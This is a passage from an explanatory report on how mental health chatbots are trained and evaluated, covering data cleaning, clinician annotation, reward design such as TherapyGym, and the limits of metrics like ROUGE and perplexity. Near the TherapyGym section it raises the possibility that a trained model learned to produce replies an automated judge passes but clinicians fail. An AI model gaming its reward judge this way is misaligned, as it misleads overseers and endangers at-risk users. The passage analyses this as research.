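Pseudonyms also offer less protection than they used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to link accounts belonging to the same person from the text alone. At best, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of their proposed matches were correct. The best older method found almost none. Someone who discusses films under one name and depression under another can no longer assume that nobody will connect the two.

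Developers' claims of anonymity therefore deserve caution. For *CPsyCoun* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues cleaned 4,700 counselling reports with automatic rules, manual rewriting and proofreading, and they state that private information was "completely removed". They still release the reports only to people who sign a privacy agreement, which is sensible because restricting access protects clients even if the cleaning missed something.

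### Keeping the relevant text

Forums contain jokes, news and arguments as well as requests for help. The simplest way to filter out irrelevant posts is by topic label. *PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used user-chosen labels to exclude questions about current news or the meaning of psychological terms.

Many newer filters use a language model to judge the text, and the choice of model can greatly change the result. Koltcov, Surkov and colleagues (2024, *Using large language models for extracting and pre-annotating texts on mental health*) had models sort 63,312 Russian forum messages into psychology, medicine or other, and discarded the last group. One model kept 43,121 messages when given the Russian text, while another kept 27,687 when given an English translation.

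Two experts then looked at 140 messages from the study's evaluation data and judged two-thirds irrelevant. They agreed 94% of the time. Most of the rejected messages were replies that made no sense without the post they answered. For example, "It passed after a month for me" could be about panic attacks or something unrelated to mental health. Filtering whole exchanges instead of separate messages would avoid much of this problem.

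Published counts do not always account for every record removed during cleaning. Badawi and colleagues cleaned PAIR, a set of exchanges from motivational interviewing, which is counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. They report removing 37 of its 318 entries, which should leave 281, but give the final number as 276. Their counts of simple, medium and complex entries add up to 277. For another dataset, CARE-Bench, they removed three of 256 transcripts and report 251 instead of 253. The gaps are small, and duplicates may explain them, but a complete log would record the reason for each deletion.

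### Separating training data from test data

Developers set some records aside before training so that they can test the model on conversations it hasn't seen. Koltcov and colleagues used 70% of their filtered messages for training and two sets of 15% each for testing. The second test set is for the final check, because developers who keep adjusting a model to improve its score on the first set will eventually fit the model to it.

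A random split can easily put nearly identical conversations in both the training and test data. If a developer randomly picks 5,000 of PsyQA's 56,000 question-and-answer pairs for testing, a test question with one other answer in the dataset has about a 91% chance of also appearing in the training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers to that question.

Some of Psy-LLM's test data may also have been in its training data, for two reasons. Lai and colleagues took 5,000 test samples from PsyQA but also report fine-tuning on 56,000 pairs from it, which is almost the whole dataset. The 56,000 figure may only be loosely rounded, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Before fine-tuning, they had also trained the model on text crawled from Yixinli, the site PsyQA came from, and that text may have included some of the test questions.

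To prevent this, developers can keep all the answers to a question, and all of a client's sessions, on the same side of the split. They also need to look for near-duplicates between the two sides, since a person who posts the same request for help on two websites may otherwise appear in both.

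## How do clinicians write, label and validate responses?

Cleaning leaves a set of readable messages and replies, and someone with clinical training then has to decide which replies are good. That decision affects the chatbot only once it takes a form that training software can use, such as a reply to imitate, a label, a score or a choice between two replies.

### Six jobs for an expert

A clinician could do any of six jobs with the invented message from earlier, "I've slept badly for weeks and I feel like a burden to everyone."

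| Job | What the clinician produces | How developers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Write an ideal reply | A reply that asks about suicidal thoughts | Train the model to produce it |
| Correct a draft | A rewritten version of "Try to think positive!" | Train the model to produce the new version, or to prefer it to the draft |
| Label techniques or risks | "Possible suicide risk" on the message | Train software to spot similar messages, or select records by label |
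| Rate on a rubric (a written scale that defines each score) | "Empathy 4 out of 5, safety 2 out of 5" | Drop low-scoring records, or train software to predict the scores |
| Rank alternatives | Reply A above reply B | Train a reward model to score A higher |
| Set the policy | "If someone feels like a burden, ask directly about suicide" | Have other raters, or software, apply the rule to thousands of records |

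Writing each reply gives the clinician the most control, but it is slow. At ten minutes a reply, 5,000 replies would take more than 800 hours. Writing a policy takes the same effort however many records it covers, but the clinician who wrote it never sees most of the replies that other people approve under it.

Correcting a draft is quicker than writing a response, and the changes show exactly what the clinician objected to. But a fluent draft can also influence the clinician's answer. They may fix one bad sentence in a six-paragraph draft and leave the rest, even though they would have asked just a single question if they had written the response themselves.

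Clinicians can also combine rating with policy by writing a separate rubric for each conversation. For HealthBench, a widely used OpenAI test, physicians wrote criteria for a good response to each of 5,000 health conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selects the 610 conversations that clinicians judged relevant to mental health and has three language models grade the replies. The physicians' judgement therefore affects the grades only through how these three models interpret the criteria.

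### Learning from approved replies

Written and corrected replies usually go into supervised fine-tuning, the kind of fine-tuning described earlier. For each token, the software computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the approved token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the clinician's next word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that word a probability of 0.01. Training therefore changes the model most where it gave the clinician's words a low probability.

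The training loss weights every token equally, regardless of how much it matters to the user, so a token in "Thank you for telling me" counts as much as one in "Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?" The model is also trained only on the approved reply, which provides no direct information about which other replies would be harmful and which would be just as good.

Labels can become part of the text that the model learns to predict. *DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on CBT dialogues in which each part of the conversation was labelled with a strategy, such as "Homework Assignments". The model learned to predict the therapist's strategy as well as the reply, so a reviewer can check whether a fault lies in the choice of strategy or in the reply itself.

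### Learning from preferences

A ranking has no obvious numerical value, so developers need a way to turn "A is better than B" into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score, r, and that the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one reply:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

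Suppose a chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts in reply A and says "Try to think positive!" in reply B. An untrained reward model might score A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the formula gives A only a 38% chance of being preferred. Because the clinician chose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, perhaps to 1.5 and −0.5. The difference is then 2, and the probability rises to 88%.

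Direct preference optimization uses the same formula but replaces r with a measure of how much more likely the chatbot has become to write the reply since this stage of training began.

The percentage depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would also give 88%. A high score therefore doesn't mean a reply is safe. The size of the difference doesn't measure danger either. If three out of four clinicians prefer A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.1, whether B is slightly clumsy or could get someone killed. A developer who wants the model to treat the dangerous reply differently from the clumsy one has to collect safety ratings as well as preferences.

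### Running an annotation round

A team that wants three clinicians to rate 500 replies for safety first needs a rubric that defines every score with examples. A score of 2 defined as "acknowledges the distress but misses a clear sign of suicide risk" is much easier to apply than one defined as "somewhat unsafe".

Next, all three clinicians hold a calibration session, in which they rate the same 20 or so replies alone, then compare scores and discuss the differences. Often the problem is the rubric. For example, one clinician may have marked a reply down for omitting a helpline number, while another thought that including one would feel dismissive. The team settles the question, rewrites the rubric and tries again with new replies.

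The clinicians then rate the 500 replies without seeing each other's scores. They should also be blinded, meaning they don't know who or what wrote each reply. Otherwise, a clinician who helped build a chatbot may rate its replies too generously, and one who distrusts chatbots may rate them too harshly.

A senior clinician or the whole group usually settles any remaining disagreements. The team should keep the original scores, since a file with only the final labels makes every decision look unanimous. It should also record who rated each reply, who made the final decision and which version of the rubric they used. The team can then find the affected records if a rater turns out to have misunderstood a category.

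Published projects usually describe some of these steps. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle high-risk mental health conversations, put six clinicians through rubric training and calibration. It thanks all six by name. OnCoCo, a German dataset for analysing online counselling, gives more detail about adjudication.

In *OnCoCo 1.0*, Albrecht, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) wanted software that could recognise what each message in a counselling conversation does, such as asking about earlier attempts to solve a problem. They drafted a list of categories from the research literature, asked trained coders to try it on real texts, then merged overly similar categories and added missing ones. The final list has 38 categories for counsellors and 28 for clients.

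The team wrote its own messages for privacy reasons, modelling them on public forums and role-play sessions. Six trained online counsellors and five student assistants labelled the 2,778 messages, with two people labelling each one independently. When the two disagreed, they discussed the message with a lead expert until they agreed on one interpretation. The paper also describes the annotators, including that all eleven were born in Germany, so readers can judge whose view of counselling the labels represent.

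OnCoCo's labels are meant for training a classifier, not a chatbot, but a developer could use the classifier to search a large dataset for replies for a clinician to review. It works well for common categories but less well for some of the rare ones that matter for safety. In the test data, it found three of the six inappropriate remarks by counsellors, though six is too few for a reliable estimate. Such remarks are rare because the experts were writing examples of good professional practice. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little informal or boundary-crossing communication in the data.

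DiaCBT instead used experts to guide a language model that wrote the dialogues. Zhou and colleagues began with 53 transcripts of CBT sessions from the American Psychological Association and a textbook. Psychology graduate students who had trained for the task and passed a test labelled each segment with one of 14 strategies. If a therapist was using two at once, the students chose the main one. The language model then used the labelled segments as examples to generate new sessions for invented clients.

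The team screened all the generated sessions by hand. It annotated a small portion and used this to develop rules for judging quality, covering correctness, reasonableness and the variety of situations. Although the language model had real sessions to follow, the team kept only 2,613 of 3,600 segments (73%). It also reworded some of the therapist's questions to sound more natural.

After training on the result, the model asked simulated clients roughly nine questions per conversation, up from four or five, and its replies were half as long. But Zhou and colleagues warn that some responses could harm users, because the model received no feedback on its own replies during fine-tuning.

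The paper's diagram shows experts reviewing and editing the generated cases. The main text describes the qualifications of only one expert, a licensed CBT therapist with more than 300 hours of counselling experience, or about four months' work at 20 sessions a week. A reader can't tell whether this therapist read all 3,600 segments or mainly advised the students. A record of who approved each segment would show which.

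Such small numbers are common. TherapyGym, discussed below, relied on two practitioners. A dataset built with one or two experts may reproduce their personal habits, which would go unnoticed because no other experts are there to disagree. Larger panels exist, but several of the best-documented ones tested finished models instead of building training data. For the benchmark *CounselBench*, 100 mental health professionals evaluated answers to real questions from the CounselChat website. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, more than 70% of them were licensed, and they gave 2,000 evaluations of 400 responses, an average of five per response.

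### OpenAI's clinician programme

OpenAI described a much larger effort, which combined most of the six jobs, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months to research that led to an update of GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries.

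Each clinician did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice. OpenAI does not report how many clinicians did each job or how many of their responses it used for training.

OpenAI wrote its policy as taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to desired and undesired responses. The taxonomies covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside mental health experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies, and the company then used the taxonomies to teach the model and measure its performance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The desired response takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft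 can do this, then suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

OpenAI released the update on October 3, 2025, and published three kinds of result later that month:

| Area | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Compliant responses in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
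| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 responses) | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians' verdicts are the most independent of these results, although the clinicians belonged to OpenAI's network and agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses in difficult conversations. OpenAI reports only relative reductions, so the 39% reduction could be a drop from 50% of responses to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. It doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

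None of the figures isolates the effect of the clinicians' work on the training data. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 model with GPT-4o, which was from an earlier generation and differed in much more than its mental health training. Some or all of the 39–52% improvement might have been there before the October update.

The automated tests do compare GPT-5 before and after the update. But according to the technical document OpenAI released with the post, language models graded the responses, checking for violations of the company's own policies. A model trained to follow a set of policies should score better on a test of those policies. The rise from 27% to 92% shows that the training worked as OpenAI intended, but not whether users were better off.

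The figures for real use also reflect other changes. OpenAI had started sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm and suicide to both the improved model and the additional safeguards.

As with Therabot, measuring the effect of the data would take a controlled comparison, in this case between copies of the same model trained on the data before and after expert review. OpenAI doesn't report one in its post. The programme is good evidence that a company can make a large model follow the company's policies much more closely, but weak evidence about how much of the change came from the clinicians' examples, ratings or advice.

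### What OpenAI has published since

In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI included mental health and emotional reliance in its standard pre-release safety tests. In February 2026, it announced new tests that simulate long conversations in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The post also mentions that a California court had combined multiple mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

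By May the clinicians were advising on how the model should use earlier conversations, as well as on what it should say. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long the chatbot should consider it.

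OpenAI also updated its policies and training to help the model detect risk that builds gradually. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses "improved by 50%", though it is unclear from the post whether this means 50 percentage points or a 50% relative increase. In conversations about harm to others, the improvement was 16%.

Such gains may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in August did significantly worse than its predecessor when simulated users talked about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. One possible reason is that the company builds its tests around hard cases, which may be too rare to appear in a trial with ordinary users.

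An outside group, Transluce, tested 77 versions of models from several companies in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. In August 2026, it reported that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with less clear requests, such as stories and role-play about suicide. This pattern is consistent with training on written policies, which are easier to apply to an open statement of intent than to a short story, but the tests can't establish what caused it.

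In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Other developers can use the test to compare finished models, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's clinicians wrote or rejected for training.

### Turning a rating scale into a reward

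Clinicians can't rate every reply that a model produces during training, so Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Stanford University, had a language model do the rating and used clinicians to check it. Their paper, *TherapyGym*, starts from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge how well a therapist conducts a CBT session. The scale covers 11 skills, including setting an agenda, working collaboratively and assigning homework, and scores each from 0 to 6.

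One study generated 116 short conversations between a simulated patient and language models of varying quality acting as the therapist. Two licensed CBT practitioners scored the models' skills as therapists and marked four safety failures: giving medical or medication advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a loss of everyday functioning. They produced 1,270 ratings. The paper first says that both practitioners annotated every conversation, but later says that both rated only 20% of them (about 23).

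The researchers then gave several language models the scale and some examples, and compared the models' scores with the practitioners'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores matched most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the two rankings of the conversations are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Its lowest correlation was 0.30, for agenda-setting.

Two skills were dropped because the practitioners did not agree well enough about them. One was guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions that help clients reach their own conclusions. Dropping it made the reward more reliable but left the chatbot with no direct reward for a central part of CBT.

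For each conversation, the judge's scores for the other nine skills become a single reward:

reward = Σ wᵢ × (scoreᵢ / 6) − Σ λⱼ × failureⱼ

Each wᵢ is the weight of a skill. Each failureⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that safety failure and 0 otherwise, and λⱼ is its penalty. Suppose the weights are equal and add up to 1. A skilful conversation that averages 4.2 out of 6 but ignores a crisis scores 0.70 minus the penalty. A mediocre but safe one that averages 3 scores 0.50. With a penalty of 0.1, training favours the conversation that ignored the crisis, 0.60 to 0.50. With a penalty of 0.3, it favours the safe one, 0.50 to 0.40. The choice of λ determines how much good technique can make up for missing a suicidal patient, so a clinician should have a say in it.

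During training, the chatbot talks to each simulated patient four times. The software compares each conversation's reward with the average for the four, then makes all the chatbot's replies in a conversation more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. A poor reply in a good conversation is therefore reinforced as much as the replies around it. The team expanded 106 patient profiles to 13,093, so one pass produces about 52,000 conversations, while the practitioners had checked the judge on 116 conversations.

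Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in this way, and clinicians then rated conversations without knowing which came from the trained version. The average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to 0.60, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. By the judge's scores, the trained model's skills were close to those of o3-mini, a larger model that had only received instructions. But the clinicians found that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations, down from 50%.

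The automated judge was more lenient than the clinicians on the trained model, reporting an average failure rate of 13% where they found 20%. It had matched their average failure rate for the untrained model, and had agreed with the practitioners on 99% of the safety labels in the original 116 conversations. The gap may be chance, since the team had set aside only 20 patient profiles for validation. It would also be expected if the model had learned to produce responses that the judge passed but a clinician would fail.

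In another test, the researchers removed the safety penalty and rewarded the model for skill alone. The judge then found an average failure rate of 43%, up from 38% before any training.

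## What do scores for accuracy and coherence measure?

Papers on mental health chatbots usually report some scores calculated by software and others given by people. The software compares a text with a model's predictions, with a reference answer or with itself, while people compare it with their own idea of a good reply. A reply can do well on most of these comparisons and still fail to address the danger the user is in.

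### Automatic measures

Perplexity comes from the same loss that developers use in fine-tuning. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If every token had a probability of 1/35, the perplexity would be 35, as if the model were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens each time. A low score means the text is predictable, and most clichés are predictable too. Scores from two models are comparable only if both are scored on the same text, split into the same tokens.

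ROUGE-L compares a reply with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. Software finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has L words:

precision = L / words in the reply

recall = L / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Papers use several versions of ROUGE. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), for example, defines ROUGE-L as recall alone. A related metric, BLEU, measures the share of the reply's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short replies.

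Distinct-n measures variety and needs no reference:

Distinct-n = different runs of n words / all runs of n words

Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. "Kill yourself" and "suicide" have no words in common, so ROUGE-L finds no match, but their embeddings should be close. BERTScore compares individual words in the same way, matching each with the word closest in meaning in the other text.

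### Human quality scales

Raters usually score a reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Accuracy is whether its factual claims are correct. Relevance is whether it addresses what the user wrote, and coherence is whether its sentences fit together without contradiction. Helpfulness is whether it would help the user deal with the problem. Empathy is whether it recognises the user's feelings and takes them seriously.

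Accuracy is an awkward measure for counselling, because much of a good reply is neither true nor false. The reply "That sounds exhausting. Have you told anyone?" contains almost nothing to check. A chatbot can therefore score well on accuracy by making very few claims.

Different tests also define similar qualities differently. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) compared three tests of how well a reply fits the user's situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same replies from one model scored 0.59 for "specificity" on one test, 0.79 for "relevance" on another and 0.47 for "active listening" on the third. The three tests agreed on the best and worst of the ten models, so a model may rank similarly on different tests even when its scores differ.

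Most measures can be applied to both the training data and the trained model:

| Measure | Use on the dataset | Use on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Find garbled or unusual records | Test how well the model predicts new conversations |
| ROUGE-L and BLEU | Find near-copies (a less common use) | Compare replies with reference answers |
| Distinct-n | Check whether the records keep using the same phrases | Detect repetitive replies |
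| Embedding similarity | Find records with the same meaning in different words | Compare the meaning of replies with reference answers |
| Accuracy, relevance and coherence | Rate the replies the model will learn from | Rate the replies it produces |
| Helpfulness and empathy | Rate the replies the model will learn from | Rate the replies it produces, or ask users |

### A good score for a dangerous reply

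Suppose a user writes, "I've been so tired lately. Yesterday I gave my dog to my sister, and now I finally feel calm." Giving away a pet and suddenly becoming calm can both be signs that someone has decided to end their life. A clinician writes this reference answer: "It sounds like you have been so tired lately, and I am glad you told me. Are you thinking about suicide?"

The reference has 21 words. Two chatbots reply:

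| Reply | Words | Longest shared sequence | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It sounds like you have been so tired lately, and I am glad you finally feel calm." | 17 | 14 words | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| B: "Giving away your dog worries me. Are you planning to kill yourself?" | 12 | 3 words ("me", "are", "you") | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Reply A congratulates the user on a warning sign and scores four times as high as reply B, which includes the necessary question. The invented wording makes the gap unusually large, but ROUGE-L, like the training loss, weights every word equally, and only a few words in a good answer may be about suicide. The clinician's own answer would still score 0.86 without its last sentence.

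*CARE* (2026) uses ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore to compare a model's Hebrew and Arabic replies with those of real crisis counsellors. It interprets ROUGE-L as a sign of whether the model preserves "the structural flow and coherence of a professional crisis intervention". Reply A would score well on ROUGE-L even though it leaves out the intervention.

The other measures are not much better at separating the two replies. Distinct-1 is 0.94 for A and 1.00 for B, because A uses "you" twice. On embedding similarity, B should gain for meaning the same as "suicide", but A should also gain for discussing the user's tiredness. A human rater who applies the definitions literally could give A full marks for relevance and coherence, and would mark it down for helpfulness only after noticing the hint in the user's message. A separate item such as "Does the reply respond to any sign of suicide risk?" prompts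 raters to look for one.

### Psy-LLM's scores

Psy-LLM shows how an early project combined the two kinds of measure. Lai and colleagues calculated automatic scores for both of its models, and six psychology students rated 200 question-and-answer pairs. In the ratings below, the students also saw the human answers from the dataset:

| Measure | WenZhong | PanGu | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
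| Perplexity (lower is better) | 38.40 | 34.56 | – |
| ROUGE-L (%) | 23.56 | 28.18 | – |
| Distinct-1 (%) | 3.55 | 4.57 | – |
| Distinct-2 (%) | 9.67 | 12.74 | – |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 4.52 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.12 | 4.83 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.96 | 4.72 |
| Logic (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.75 | 4.56 |

PanGu did better than WenZhong on every measure, which is unsurprising because it has three times as many parameters. The difference in perplexity is hard to interpret because WenZhong's training text had no punctuation.

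When the students rated the two models without the human answers beside them, PanGu scored 3.87 for helpfulness instead of 3.54. Raters judge a reply partly against the others they have just read, so a 3.87 in one paper may be no better than a 3.54 in another.

The paper's sample replies have problems that the scores don't reflect. Asked only how to deal with depression, PanGu offered a hug and told the user, "I understand that you are feeling very sad and disappointed with your family situation." Lai and colleagues call the reply coherent and highly valuable, although the question had not mentioned a family. WenZhong digressed into advice about where and when to study.

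None of the eight measures is about safety, so the table can't show how either model would answer someone at risk. An average would also hide a rare failure. If one dangerous reply among 200 scored 1 instead of 4, the average would fall by only 0.015.

### Small models and the reply that repeated the question

Such evaluations didn't end with Psy-LLM. Maurya, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of lightweight large language models for AI-based mental health*, fine-tuned four models small enough to run on a phone. They used about 20,500 questions and answers from public datasets, then relied on ROUGE, BLEU, perplexity and the opinion of one person who was not an expert. They calculated perplexity for each model's answer to a single question about how to deal with anxiety:

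| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Perplexity | Answer to the anxiety question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.36 | 25.4 | 3.75 | Suggested therapy and breathing exercises |
| GODEL-base | 0.23 | 6.6 | 3.40 | Offered to help identify triggers |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.20 | 3.0 | 6.20 | Offered to develop coping strategies |
| T5-small | 0.19 | 3.1 | 1.78 | Repeated the question twice |

The useless answer had the best perplexity by far, because once a model is stuck in a loop, each word is easy to predict from the previous repetition. The model that gave this answer ranked last on ROUGE-L, so using several measures did help here.

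BART-base, the overall winner, had a different fault. Its advice on panic attacks ended with "You can also contact me via my website" and a web address. The model had probably learned this from therapists who advertised their practices in their answers. If a reference answer contained the same advertisement, copying it would raise the model's ROUGE score.

The scores may also be too high. Two of the four datasets came from CounselChat, and Maurya and colleagues report removing duplicates before they combined the datasets but not afterwards, so some test answers may also have been in the training data. They acknowledge that their human evaluation was informal and plan to involve counsellors in future work.

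Fine-tuning can raise these scores without making the replies better. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 synthetic conversations between patients and doctors in *When Metrics Disagree*. BLEU rose by 549%, though only from 0.003 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.17 to 0.21. GPT-4 scored 20 replies from each version and rated the fine-tuned model slightly lower for accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and comprehensiveness, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning clearly made the replies more like the training data, but neither method showed whether the medical advice had improved, and no clinician checked it.

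### CounselBench

*CounselBench* asked 100 mental health professionals directly, recruiting them through the freelancing site Upwork and checking each person's credentials. They included 25 licensed professional counsellors, 18 licensed clinical social workers, ten psychologists and one psychiatrist. Some of the 100 were still training or working under supervision.

The CounselChat questions covered 20 topics, with five questions on each. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered every question, and the fourth answer was the most popular one a therapist had posted on the site before 2022. Five clinicians rated each answer without knowing who had written it or that language models had written any of the answers.

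The six dimensions include toxicity and medical advice. Toxicity covers harmful, dismissive or stigmatising language. Medical advice is a yes-or-no question about whether the answer gives guidance that only a licensed professional should give.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Online therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
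| Specificity (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Medical advice ("yes" ratings) | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

Llama 3.3 was the best on five dimensions, but clinicians flagged it for giving medical advice twice as often as GPT-4. One reason is that GPT-4 declined to help and recommended a professional in about a third of its answers. An overall quality score would favour Llama without showing the extra risk.

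Medical advice was the most prominent safety concern. GPT-4 sometimes recommended specific drugs, such as a common class of antidepressants. All three models sometimes suggested techniques such as mindfulness or CBT, which clinicians thought needed professional guidance. The medical advice flag records both kinds of advice as a "yes" despite their very different severity, so the percentages don't show how dangerous the advice was.

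The therapists' low scores don't show that chatbots are better at therapy, because the therapists were writing informal posts on a public website. In a session, a therapist could ask questions before giving an opinion.

The team then gave the same survey to several language models (the paper gives the number as both eight and nine). The models mostly scored the answers higher than the clinicians had, often giving perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. All of them gave every source the lowest toxicity score. When asked to identify problem sentences, most models found none of the toxic or incorrect ones that at least two clinicians had flagged. Some models found a few examples of medical advice.

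The paper also criticises the judges' rankings, because every judge placed Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality while the clinicians placed it below. But the clinicians' averages were nearly tied, at 3.26 and 3.28. The sentences the judges missed are much stronger evidence against them, because two people had independently found those specific faults.

For the second part of the project, ten of the clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults seen in the first part. The faults were naming specific drugs, suggesting therapy techniques, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic and making unsupported assumptions. Nine models answered each question three times, which produced 3,240 responses.

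GPT-5 named a drug in 97% of its responses to questions designed to elicit drug names, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But none of GPT-5's responses to the questions about apathy were apathetic, compared with 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. More detailed and engaged answers also include more content that a clinician would want left out.

GPT-4.1 labeled each response as containing the fault or not. A mental health professional checked 96 of these labels and agreed with 72.9% of them. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between models means little, but the disagreement could hardly explain a gap as large as 97% to 25%.

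### Where automatic scores help

Automatic measures are good at finding broken text and need little enough computation to run on every record. Very high perplexity often indicates garbled characters or the wrong language. T5-small answered a question about panic attacks by writing "I'm sorry to hear about your panic attacks" three times. Only 8 of the reply's 24 words are distinct, which gives it a Distinct-1 score of 0.33, compared with 0.83 for GODEL-base's normal reply to the same question. Software can find thousands of such records in minutes, leaving the rest for clinicians to read. Inspecting the records with extreme scores is safer than deleting them automatically, since some may be frantic messages.

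Reference-based scores can also reflect expert opinion when good answers resemble each other. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) tested them on reports about dental scans. Correlations between BLEU or ROUGE-L and clinicians' judgements were about 0.55 in absolute value for overall preference and 0.45 to 0.48 for medical safety. However, two good replies to a grieving person may have almost nothing in common, unlike two good reports on the same scan, which should list the same findings. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI in psychology, describes BLEU as suitable for educational text but warns that it may miss what makes a counselling reply effective.

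Guidance from experts can lower the scores a language model gives to a chatbot's answers. *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (Park, Abbasian and colleagues, 2024) put 100 questions to GPT-3.5, and mental health experts scored its answers out of 10 using five questions about safety. The experts' average was 6.5. Without guidance, GPT-4 gave the same answers an average of 9.81. GPT-4's average fell to 9.18 when it had the experts' five questions, and to 8.97 when it also had their ideal answers. Mistral's average fell from 9.60 to 8.10, while Gemini's hardly changed.

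The paper reports that mean absolute error fell from 3.14 to 2.29 for GPT-4 and from 2.92 to 1.43 for Mistral. This error should measure how far a judge's scores were from the experts' on a typical answer. But for 14 of the 15 scoring methods, the published error equals the method's average score minus about 6.67, so it seems to measure only how high the method's scores were overall. A judge could rate bad answers high and good answers low and still have an error near zero.

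The same doubt applies to the paper's best results, 0.63 for embedding similarity and 0.31 for a judge that could search the web. Park and colleagues found that every method except the web-searching judge gave overly high scores to the answers that experts had scored lowest, which are the most important ones for a safety check to catch.

LLM judges are more reliable for some qualities than others. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four language models with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The models scored too generously overall, but were reliable on guidance and informativeness. They were less precise on empathy and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance. A developer could reasonably use an LLM judge to discard uninformative replies and still have clinicians check for safety.

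The three judges in *HealthBench-Psych* came from different companies but ranked 20 models almost identically. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on one company's judge, but all three could still miss the same problem, as the judges in *CounselBench* did with toxicity.

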